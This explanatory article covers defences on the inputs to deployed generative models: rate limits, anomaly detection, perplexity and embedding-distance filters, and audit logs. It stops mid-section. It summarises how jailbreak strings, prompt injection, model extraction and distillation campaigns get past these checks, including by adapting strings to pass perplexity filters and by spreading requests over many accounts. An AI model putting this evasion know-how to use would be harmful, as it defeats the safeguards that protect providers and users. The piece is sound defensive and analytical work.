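# Rate limits, anomaly detection and audit logs on the inputs to deployed generative models

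## What users supply to a generative model, and where the three defences act

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many examples. Most people use these models through online services, where the organisation running the model, called the provider, passes users' requests to it and returns the results. Users control much of the output through what they write in their requests. This control is the purpose of the service, but it also enables much of the misuse. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) point out in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that attackers who cannot alter a model can still craft inputs that make it generate sensitive content.

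Three of the defences that act on those inputs come from older computer security. A rate limit caps how much an account, a network address or an organisation may request in a given time. Anomaly detection flags inputs or traffic that differ statistically from normal use. An audit log records requests and the provider's decisions about them, so that someone can reconstruct and check events later.

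### Conditioning inputs

A conditioning input is anything a user supplies that steers what the model produces. The name comes from probability theory. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, define the task of an image generator as drawing a sample from a conditional distribution. With *c* for the input and *y* for the output, the definition reads:

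*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *c*)

The output is a random draw from the outputs that are probable given the input, *c*. The same *c* can yield many different pictures, and changing *c* changes which pictures are likely. In a diffusion model, the type that Zhan and colleagues survey, generation starts from random noise, and a neural network removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. The network receives *c* along with the unfinished picture, so the input can shape the result at every step.

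| Kind of input | Example |
|---|---|
| Text prompt | "A lighthouse in fog, in watercolour" |
| Uploaded document | A forty-page contract that the user wants in summary |
| Reference image | A photograph of a shop's mug, for use in an advertisement |
| Inpainting mask | An overlay that marks the patch of sky the model should repaint |
| Edge or depth map | The outlines of a room, or a grey picture in which brightness stands for distance |
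| Voice sample | Thirty seconds of a narrator's speech, for a synthetic voice to imitate |
| Setting | The seed, a number that fixes the starting noise; the guidance strength, which sets how closely the output must follow the prompt |

Edge and depth maps are examples of control maps, which are images that set the output's layout but not its content. Control maps differ in how tightly they constrain the output. *Grounding Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Controlled High-Quality Image Generation* (2025) describes scribbles as vague conditions that users can easily draw, and segmentation maps, which assign each pixel to a region, as much finer control. Keypoints specify a skeleton, usually of a human pose.

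Settings may matter for security because an investigator could need them to reproduce an output. Zhan and colleagues note that one family of sampling methods becomes deterministic when the random term in each step is zero. In that case, the same model with the same seed and inputs should, in principle, give the same picture again, but an investigator can't reproduce it this way if the record leaves out the seed.

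One request often carries several of these inputs. OpenAI's *Create image edit*, a reference page for developers who use the company's image models, describes a request that can include up to 16 images, a prompt, a mask, and settings for size and quality. Another setting lets the developer choose between standard and less restrictive moderation.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a city councillor, paints a mask over her empty hand and types "add a thick envelope of banknotes". Documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft, along with security guidance for software developers from the non-profit OWASP, shows roughly what happens next.

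The service first identifies the account behind each request, before considering the content, usually from a login or from the secret key that a developer's software sends. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, an organisation may have to verify its identity before it can use the image models. Identification is harder when a request comes through somebody else's app, because the key belongs to the app and not to the person using it. OpenAI therefore provides an optional field, the safety identifier, where the app's developer can send a stable code for each end user. OpenAI advises developers to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled code, so that the field does not reveal who the person is.

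The rate limit acts next. The service adds the request to a running count for that account and compares the count with a cap. The check needs only the identity, the time and the number of requests so far. It lets a single edit through, but it can delay or refuse requests that exceed the cap.

The service examines the photograph and the prompt only at the input check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the September release of two of the company's image models, describes two layers. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A separate safety model then examines all the text and images bound for the generator, and OpenAI also analyses the images and prompt together to find malicious edits. The combined analysis matters in the councillor's case because the photograph and the sentence about banknotes are each innocent,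 but together they request a fake picture of a bribe. If the check blocks the request, the developer may receive an error that gives a broad category, such as harassment, and the stage at which the block occurred, but not the classifier's internal labels or scores.

If nothing blocks the request, the model generates the picture, and the safety model examines it before the user can see it. This last check can catch a bad picture even when the inputs did not look suspicious, but only after the provider has used the computing time to generate it.

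The service should also write a log entry. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks that work through a model's inputs, suggests recording the time, the account or session, the input, the detectors that fired, the model version, the output and any blocking action, as far as privacy law allows. A log entry prevents nothing by itself, but it helps the service find out which account made the picture when the councillor complains a week later.

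A person may review a request afterwards, but probably won't. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud service, runs algorithms that search for signs of recurring abuse. If they find any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, usually by AI models but by employees where necessary. Employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern, and they then confirm or correct the automated classification. Microsoft can restrict or suspend a customer's access. It also exempts some approved customers from storage and human review, although automated review may continue for them.

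There is probably too much traffic for people to review more than a selection of it. The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models, or about 5,000 a second, though nobody has independently audited that figure. A reviewer is unlikely to find by chance what the automated steps miss.

### Harmful inputs and unusual inputs

The input checks in OpenAI's system card classify content by comparing a request with a policy that describes what is harmful. Anomaly detection, as OWASP defines it, instead tests whether an input is "odd", meaning invalid or very different from the model's training data, using no knowledge of what malicious input looks like.

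Whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether it is harmful. A prompt in Cornish for a drawing of a lighthouse is harmless but unusual, because very few people write to image generators in Cornish. The request about the councillor is harmful, but it consists of an ordinary portrait, a small mask and a short English sentence. An anomaly detector might well flag the lighthouse prompt and pass the bribe request. OWASP acknowledges that both kinds of error occur, and adds that attackers craft some inputs specifically to look normal.

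Anomaly detection is still useful because it may flag an attack that nobody has yet described, while a content classifier needs someone to have anticipated the harm. It can also be applied to behaviour as well as content. An account that usually sends thirty requests a day and suddenly sends thirty thousand is anomalous even if each request is harmless. OWASP lists responses that range from ignoring the signal to stopping the model. Because many odd inputs are innocent, oddness alone seems a better reason to look more closely than to block.

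### Measuring similarity, and remembering earlier requests

A detector needs a measure of distance to identify an input as unusual or two inputs as nearly the same. Detectors usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent inputs, so that similar inputs lie close together. Comparing letters or pixels one by one works badly because two sentences can have the same meaning but share almost no words.

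Take a toy version with three numbers. "Draw a lighthouse" might become (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), "sketch a beacon by the sea" (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and "summarise this contract" (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The lighthouse and the beacon score 0.99, while the lighthouse and the contract score 0.27. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. OWASP recommends such comparisons for text and sound, and adds measures of visual structure for images.

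A detector can apply such a measure to one request or to many. A stateless check looks at each request alone, as when a filter judges a prompt and then discards it. Stateful detection compares a request with earlier ones. Microsoft describes its models as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or outputs, so stateful detection needs a separate query store, which is a record of past requests or of their fingerprints (their embeddings, for example).

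Suppose a provider refuses a request, and the user rewords it thirty times. Each version may be barely within the rules when judged alone, but thirty tightly clustered embeddings from one account within an hour are much harder to explain as innocent. OWASP advises comparing inputs across a window of time, not only with the previous request. It also identifies a weakness in the method, which depends on knowing which requests come from the same person.

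A rate limit is stateful too, though only barely. The service remembers how many requests came in and nothing about what they contained.

### How many requests an attack needs

The number of requests behind a misuse goes a long way towards deciding which defence can touch it.

The fake bribe needs only one request, so a rate limit is useless against it. OWASP acknowledges that attacks that succeed on the first try escape rate limits entirely. Stateful detection has nothing to compare the request with. Prevention therefore depends on the stateless check of the content, with some help from anomaly detection if the input looks unusual. The audit log can only help identify the culprit afterwards.

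Repeated attempts at a refused request take dozens to thousands of inputs. OWASP estimates that attacks that manipulate a model's instructions or extract its training data take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, though ready-made inputs sometimes work at once. Searching for an input that fools a model takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing of its internals, and roughly a tenth as many with full knowledge. These figures are rules of thumb, and OWASP cites no measurements for them. Stateful detection is most useful in this range because the attempts resemble one another, and a rate limit slows the search, which gives the provider time to notice. Both are less effective when the attacker can search on a similar model elsewhere. By OWASP's count, the search then requires no queries to the target, and the provider sees only the finished request.

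Some misuse, such as illicit distillation, requires a very large number of requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is standard practice when a company does it with its own models, but illicit when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. Providers alleged this of several campaigns they reported in 2026. OWASP, which calls the illicit form model exfiltration, estimates that the number of queries grows with the diversity of the inputs the copy has to handle. Each query can be an ordinary question that passes a content check, but the volume of the traffic or its suspiciously even coverage of subjects may reveal the collector.

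Attacks that exhaust computing capacity also depend on volume. An attacker sends so many requests, or requests that need so much computation, that the service slows down or fails for everybody else. Rate limits directly counter this threat, and RAND, an American research organisation, lists them in its tables of AI security controls mainly as protection against such overuse. RAND does not list them against model theft. OWASP does include large-scale copying among their targets, but it claims only that rate limits slow an attack and raise its cost, so the two disagree less than they appear to. RAND lists anomaly detection as a control for crafted inputs and abusive traffic, and recommends logs that reveal whether someone has altered the record of inputs and outputs.

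### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Every detector misses some misuse and flags some innocent requests, and a single figure for "accuracy" hides which of the two is happening. Imagine a test on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that the provider chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. OWASP advises providers to run the detector on normal use and set the threshold where the false-positive rate is still tolerable. The tolerable rate depends heavily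 on how rare misuse is, and in live traffic misuse is likely to be far rarer than the one in ten in this example.

Published figures seldom give both rates. OpenAI tested its image safeguards on prompts that it had written to produce forbidden pictures. Of the two models released in September, an unsafe picture got through for 1.09% of the prompts with one and 1.41% with the other. For the first model, the filters' true-positive rate was below 98.91%, because 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture and gave the filters nothing to catch. The safeguards blocked another 21.9%. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, which is a generous assumption, the filters caught about 95% of the unsafe pictures. The test contained no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have got a perfect score, and the test cannot give a false-positive rate.

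## Rate limits: how they work and what they cost an attacker

A rate limit applies regardless of what requests contain, so the protection it gives depends mostly on how many requests the misuse needs, how fast one account is allowed to send them and how many accounts the attacker controls.

### Token buckets and windows

A common way to enforce a limit is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket of tokens, and every request uses one up. These tokens are permits, and have nothing to do with text tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The provider chooses a capacity, which is the most permits the bucket can hold, and a refill rate. For each account the service stores only the current level and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the service works through four steps:

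1. It multiplies the seconds since the last update by the refill rate and adds that many permits.
2. If the level now exceeds the capacity, it cuts the level back to the capacity.
3. If the bucket holds at least one permit, it removes one and lets the request through.
4. If not, it refuses the request, or holds it until a permit arrives.

Suppose the capacity is 20 and the refill rate is one permit per second. An account that has been idle for a while has a full bucket. If it sends 25 requests at the same instant, 20 go through and 5 fail. Four seconds later the bucket holds four permits, enough for four more requests. Starting from a full bucket, the most requests the account can get through in *t* seconds is

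capacity + refill rate × *t*

which comes to 20 + 3,600 = 3,620 in the first hour. The capacity sets how large a burst the service tolerates. Over a week the burst hardly matters, and the refill rate sets nearly everything.

Anthropic uses this method, according to *Rate limits*, its reference page for developers who build on its Claude models. The page says that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can cause errors even when the total for the minute is well under 60.

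The simplest alternative is the fixed window, a counter that resets at the start of each minute. With a cap of 60 a minute, a user can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, so 120 arrive within two seconds. The service can avoid this by storing the time of every request and counting those from the past 60 seconds, but that takes much more memory and processing.

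Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a compromise that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from hostile traffic, adopted in 2017. This sliding window needs only two counts, one for the current minute and one for the minute before, and assumes that the earlier requests came at an even pace. In Desgats's example the cap is 50 a minute, and a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute still lies within the past 60 seconds, so the estimate is

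42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

and one more request takes the client over the cap. Cloudflare checked the approximation on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it had wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. The choice of method probably makes little difference to an attacker who plans to send requests for days, because the long-run average is the same. It matters more to ordinary users, whose requests often come in bursts.

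### What providers count

One request can ask for a one-word answer or a summary of a whole book, so the number of requests is a poor measure of load. Providers therefore apply several caps at once, and the customer is limited by whichever they reach first. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, text tokens, images and, for some streaming models, minutes of audio. Anthropic counts input and output text separately. Google also caps how much a customer can spend in any ten minutes. Spending is the closest of these measures to processor time, since prices roughly follow the amount of computing a request requires.

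The provider must also decide whose requests to add together. If it counted each secret key separately, a customer could raise the limit by creating more keys. Google counts per project, OpenAI per organisation and per project, and Anthropic per organisation. One Google project's limit covers all the apps and network addresses that use it, according to *Rate limits and quotas* in the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Where users don't log in, OWASP suggests approximating identity by network address or by device fingerprint, a set of technical details that tends to single out one machine. A provider could also add together all the accounts that pay with the same card.

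The next table shows limits that applied in the second half of 2026. The image limits come from OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, the reference page for one of the company's image models. Google shows each customer's request limits only on an account page, but it publishes its spending limits.

| Service | Lowest standard or paid tier | Highest published tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute; $500 a month | 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
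| OpenAI, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 5 images and 100,000 tokens a minute; $100 a month | 250 images and 8 million tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
| Google, Gemini models | $10 in ten minutes | $200 in ten minutes |

The monthly spending caps can matter more than the per-minute limits. At five images a minute, a customer would generate 216,000 images in 30 days. A $100 cap would allow less than a twentieth of a cent for each, which buys about 15 tokens at OpenAI's price of $30 per million tokens of image output. An image takes far more tokens than that, so a customer in the lowest tier can work at full speed for only a small part of the month.

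### How long an attack takes, and what another account costs

Suppose that some misuse needs *Q* requests and that the attacker has *K* accounts, each of which may send *r* requests a minute. Together the accounts send *rK* requests a minute, so the attack takes

*T* = *Q* / (*rK*)

minutes. One million requests at 60 a minute take 11.6 days from one account and 2.8 hours from 100. For *r* one should use the tightest limit averaged over the whole attack, which may well be the monthly spending cap. The formula also assumes that the work divides neatly among the accounts. It does if the attacker has a fixed list of questions to ask, as in much distillation. If each attempt depends on the answer to the last one, extra accounts help less.

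OWASP recommends using this kind of estimate to judge whether a limit is worth having. In its example, 10,000 requests at one a minute take about seven days, which may be enough of a delay if somebody is watching for the attack. OWASP also says every breach of a limit should be logged. But an attacker with enough accounts can stay under every limit. One of the distillation campaigns that providers reported in 2026 sent about six requests per account per day.

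Turning the formula round gives the price of speed. An attacker who wants to finish in time *T* needs *Q*/(*rT*) accounts, and if each account costs *c*, the accounts together cost

*cQ* / (*rT*)

An attacker who wants to send a million requests in one day needs 12 accounts if each account is limited to 60 requests a minute. At ten cents an account, that costs $1.20. If the provider cuts the limit to six a minute, the attacker needs 116 accounts, which cost $11.60, and every honest customer is also held to a tenth of the previous rate. If accounts cost $50 each, those 116 accounts cost $5,800. A rate limit's value therefore depends on the price of another account, and when accounts are nearly free, no limit that ordinary customers could tolerate will do much to deter an attacker.

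Identity and payment checks are useful mainly because they raise *c*. OWASP suggests CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be hard for software), multifactor authentication and identity verification, all of which make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. An honest customer usually passes such a check once, while an attacker must pass it for every account. The check works best if it depends on something scarce. Let's Encrypt (2025), a free service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, faced the same problem because it required neither contact details nor email verification. It chose to count certificates per registered domain, since domains cost money.

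Providers of generative models use payment history in a similar way. OpenAI moves a customer to its first paid tier after $5 of payments and to its fifth after $1,000. The net cost of each account to an attacker is lower than these amounts, because the money also buys requests that the attacker wanted anyway. Google also requires customers to wait 3 days after their first payment for its second tier and 30 days for its third. An attacker gets nothing in return for waiting, but one who plans ahead can let many accounts age at the same time. Anthropic may start new organisations in an evaluation tier with lower limits, and describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

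These checks do little to stop an attacker who takes over an account that has already passed them. OWASP lists stolen passwords, hijacked sessions and misuse by authorised insiders among the risks that remain. To get another account, the attacker then has to steal or buy one, and the victim may have built up a generous limit over years.

A provider can also cap the total traffic from all accounts. An attacker can't raise this cap by opening more accounts, but the attacker's requests use up capacity that honest customers share. The cap seems useful as a last protection for the machines, but much less useful for stopping one attacker among millions of users.

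### What a cap does to repeated attempts

Many attempts at misuse fail most of the time, and the attacker simply tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a safeguard holds 999 times in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001), an attacker's chance of at least one success is 2% after 20 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. When this chance is small, it is roughly *pN*, where *N* is the number of attempts, so halving the number of attempts reduces it about as much as halving the safeguard's failure rate.

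The effect of a cap depends on whether it limits the total number of attempts, *N*, or only their pace. An attacker can make 1,000 attempts in 17 minutes at 60 a minute, or in 50 days at 20 a day, but the chance of success at the end is 63% either way. If the provider suspends the account after 20 refused requests, it limits *N*, at least until the attacker opens another account.

Attempts are rarely independent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates in tests of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for a later model.

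Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100. The measured 63% is far lower, probably because some targets are easy to attack and others are almost impossible. Suppose, for example, that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.002 against half of all targets and never succeeds against the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts now succeed only 43% of the time, and the success rate can never exceed 50%. The formula can also underestimate success, because an attacker who learns from each refusal increases *p*.

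How strict a cap on attempts must be also depends on how good the safeguard is. Even if attempts on the later model were independent, with each succeeding 0.2% of the time, an attacker would have only a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A cap that isn't very strict can therefore keep the total risk low, but if the safeguard failed once in 20 attempts, the cap would have to be so low that ordinary users would constantly run into it.

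### How many queries model extraction needed

Model extraction is an attempt to recover a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this for the final layer of some commercial models. That layer is a table of weights which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models, and confirmed that the widths they found for the layer were correct. The query counts for four of the models are upper bounds:

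| Model | Finding the layer's width | Copying the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million queries, $200 | Under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million queries, $800 | Under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimated) |

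The last two figures in the right-hand column are estimates because Carlini and colleagues chose not to copy the layer from the two larger models, to protect the weights.

The fees for the small models were so low that price alone gave almost no protection, but a strict rate limit would have given a good deal, at least against a single account. At 60 queries a minute, one account would need up to 231 days to make the 20 million queries that cost $4. At 4,000 a minute, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, it would need three and a half days.

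OpenAI and Google nevertheless responded by changing what their interfaces allow. The attack relied on a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and it needed a tenth as many queries when the attacker could also see the model's output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing requests that use both features, among other measures, and report that the two companies introduced defences of this kind. In the formula for *T*, the providers raised *Q* and left *r* alone. A tenfold increase in *Q* delays an attacker as much as a tenfold cut in the rate limit, but blocking the combination inconveniences only the customers who used both features together.

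Carlini and colleagues also considered a rate limit on the first setting, counted separately for each prompt, and found it awkward. The service would have to store every user's queries. To stop an attacker from spreading queries over many accounts, it would have to pool the queries of all customers, which creates a serious privacy risk.

These results concern one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. The counts are therefore of little use for judging distillation, which copies the model's behaviour and doesn't need its weights.

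### Floods and runaway bills

Rate limits protect best against floods, where the volume of requests does the damage. The check comes before the model runs, so refusing a request takes very little computation compared with answering it. Desgats reports that Cloudflare's limiter withstood attacks of up to 400,000 requests a second on a single website without degrading the site for legitimate users.

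Generative models need more than a cap on requests, because a few very long inputs can use as much computing time as thousands of short ones. Token caps address much of this problem, and OpenAI sets a separate limit for long inputs on models that accept them. OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic may grow. Once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute, it advises increasing that rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may refuse requests that exceed this pace even if they are within the customer's other limits. At that pace, growing from one million to ten million tokens a minute takes six increases, or about an hour and a half. This gives the provider time to make room for legitimate growth and makes a sudden flood from one customer easier to contain.

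Limits on individual customers can't stop many accounts from overloading a provider together, since each may stay within its limit while their combined requests exceed what the machines can handle. The provider then has to turn away requests from everyone, including people who did nothing unusual. OpenAI uses a separate error message for an overloaded model, so developers can tell this apart from exceeding their own limits.

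A flood of requests can use up a developer's budget before it strains the provider's computing capacity. If a thief gets hold of the developer's secret key, or a user sends excessive requests through the developer's app, the developer pays. Google says its spending limits guard against unexpected charges, but a spending cap can also replace a large bill with an outage. When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless it gets a higher limit sooner. Someone who floods a small company's chatbot with requests early in the month might put it out of service for weeks. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set limits for each of their own users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

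### What limits cost legitimate users

Schools, offices and mobile networks often put many people behind one network address, so a limit per address treats them as one heavy user. A paying customer complained of a per-address block on Google's developer forum, in *Can someone clarify the rate limits for the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*. After about 200 image requests, sent at roughly 60 a minute, the customer received an error message that there had been too many requests from the address, with an instruction to wait 15 minutes. The complaint is unverified, and Google's documentation describes limits per project, so the block may have come from another part of the service.

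Counting by organisation avoids that problem but creates a similar one, because an organisation's users share one limit. If 30 pupils use a drawing app on OpenAI's lowest paid tier, which allows five images a minute, and all request an image at the same time, the last pupil waits about six minutes. A token bucket with a capacity of 30 would serve the whole class at once and still hold the average over the day to five a minute. A much larger shared limit can also run out. *Bug Report*, an unverified post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a cap of 4,000 input images a minute that seemed to apply to many users together and left most of them unable to make pictures.

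OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the limit, so an app that immediately resends failed requests may lock itself out for longer. Developers can avoid this by making the app wait longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, so that many copies don't retry at the same moment. Even a brief refusal is unacceptable in some uses, and OWASP names emergency dispatch and medical triage among the systems where a provider may have to do without a rate limit.

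Limits that grow with spending also favour customers with more money. In OpenAI's top tier, a customer can make 50 times as many images a minute as in the lowest paid tier. A well-funded attacker can pay to reach the higher tiers, while a student or a small charity may stay at the bottom.

Rate limits slow safety evaluators as well as attackers. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes ten hours at five images a minute. A study of 50 kinds of forbidden image would take three weeks of continuous requests, if the monthly spending cap allowed it. Evaluators can ask for higher limits, and a provider that knows who they are can grant them at little risk, but Google promises only to do its best to review such requests. Large-scale independent testing may therefore depend on the consent of the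 company whose model is being tested.

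## Detecting an unusual text prompt

Unlike rate limits, two statistical scores measure how unusual a prompt's text is. Perplexity measures how improbable the words are under a language model, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the prompt's embedding lies from those of normal traffic. Both are stateless and require no examples of misuse.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt of *n* tokens, perplexity is

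exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens) )

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose "Draw a red lighthouse" splits into four tokens with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the preceding text | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| a | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| red | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| lighthouse | 0.04 | −3.22 |

The logarithms add up to −9.21 and average −2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. A model that assigned equal probability to ten possible tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

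If the last token of a short prompt is a clump of punctuation to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, the perplexity jumps to 141. In a 100-token prompt whose other 99 tokens have a perplexity of 10, the same clump raises the perplexity to only 11.2. Some filters therefore split the prompt into short windows and flag it if any window's perplexity is too high.

The scoring model has already learned its probabilities from general text, so the provider only has to fit the threshold. The provider can score a large sample of normal prompts and set the threshold at the value that 99% of them fall below. The false-positive rate will then be about 1%, as long as traffic still resembles the sample. The provider can refuse a prompt that exceeds the threshold or send it to a slower, more careful check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points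 out that scoring may require almost no extra computation, because a model computes these probabilities anyway when it processes a prompt.

### Distance from normal traffic

Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, works on embeddings. With *x* for the prompt's embedding, *μ* for the mean embedding of normal traffic and *S* for the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together, the distance is

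*d*(*x*) = √( (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) )

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of normal traffic. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently in normal traffic with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02. A prompt that is 0.2 from the mean on the first number and at the mean on the second scores 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. A prompt that is at the mean on the first number and 0.1 from the mean on the second scores 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, although it is half as far away in ordinary distance.

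The covariance also makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations. Suppose both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise together. A prompt with both numbers one unit above their means gets a score of 1.03. A prompt with the first number one unit above its mean and the second one unit below gets 4.47, even though neither number is unusual by itself.

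The provider fits *μ* and *S* on the embeddings of normal prompts, then sets the threshold as it would for perplexity, preferably on normal prompts left out of the fit. The fit needs many prompts because the covariance matrix of a 1,000-number embedding has 500,500 distinct entries. As before, the provider can refuse flagged prompts or examine them more closely.

A single mean is a crude summary of the prompts people send to a language model. Prompts tend to form clusters, such as code, contracts and poems, and the mean may fall between them, where there are hardly any real prompts. A provider can fit a mean for each cluster, but it has to decide how many clusters there are. Misuse that was already common when the provider collected its sample will look normal, because the means are fitted to it too.

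The perplexity and distance scores should catch different kinds of unusual prompts. A fluent question about an obscure mineral may have a low perplexity and a large distance, while a familiar request with a few nonsense characters at the end may have a high perplexity and a small distance.

### What the first perplexity filters caught

Interest in perplexity filters grew in 2023, after Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for strings of odd characters that often make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested these filters on five open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Without a filter, the strings worked in 96% of attempts on the most vulnerable model and 4% on the least. A plain perplexity filter let through at most 1% of the strings, and a filter that used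 ten-token windows let through none.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed the filter by design. The filter was meant only to detect adversarial strings, and preventing harm depended on the models' own training.

The filters also flagged a good deal of harmless text. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The plain filter's rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1%, depending on which model scored the text. Jain and colleagues considered these rates far too high to justify refusing every flagged prompt. They suggested using the score to decide which prompts get further treatment, or as one clue in a search for malicious users.

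Attackers who knew about the filter could adapt their strings to get past the plain version almost every time, but the windowed version still caught most of them, and adapting made the strings less effective. With the strongest adaptation, the strings still worked on the models in 52% of attempts, and 32% of the strings passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues attributed the attackers' difficulty to the search programs then available, so these figures are weak evidence of what an attacker could do in 2026.

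In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-made attack prompts, 79 fluent, human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but the jailbreaks scored about the same as normal text.

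Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, but these prompts were often very short, whereas an attack string makes a prompt long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. On the test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones.

Two years later, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reported the same pattern in Google's tests on its Gemini models, where the attacks were hidden in emails that the model retrieved. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. Since an attacker can usually write readable text, the filter mainly removes one easy, automated way of attacking.

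### Why rarity is a poor stand-in for harm

The human-written jailbreaks did not look unusual, but plenty of innocent text does. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in short prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspelled English, irregular symbols or words from other languages. Single-word prompts, such as "continue" or "thanks", sometimes produced no valid score. These prompts make sense within a conversation, but a check on one message alone is made without that context. Pasted data would probably have high perplexity too, since a column of part numbers is about as predictable as random characters.

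Language matters because a scoring model gives low probabilities to kinds of text it has rarely seen. Some evidence on the size of this effect comes from a related problem, detecting AI-written text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tests a detector that shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes. On one benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written texts with either GPT-2 or GPT-Neo as the scoring model. On a multilingual benchmark, it wrongly flagged 6.1% with GPT-2 and 0.0% with GPT-Neo. Prompt filters may have quite different rates, but a provider that tested only on the first benchmark would have seen no reason to prefer either scoring model.

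Dialects probably cause similar trouble, because someone who writes in Scots or Nigerian Pidgin uses spellings and word orders that are rare in most training text. The benchmark figures above compare languages and don't measure the effect of dialect.

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between languages. Suppose 5% of a provider's prompts are in languages that the scoring model handles poorly, and the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% overall. If all the false positives fall on that 5%, the filter wrongly flags one in five of those prompts and none of the others. Separate thresholds for each language would even out the rates, but the provider would need enough normal traffic in each language to set them.

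### Detectors that read the model's activations

Much of the more recent work on input detectors looks inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

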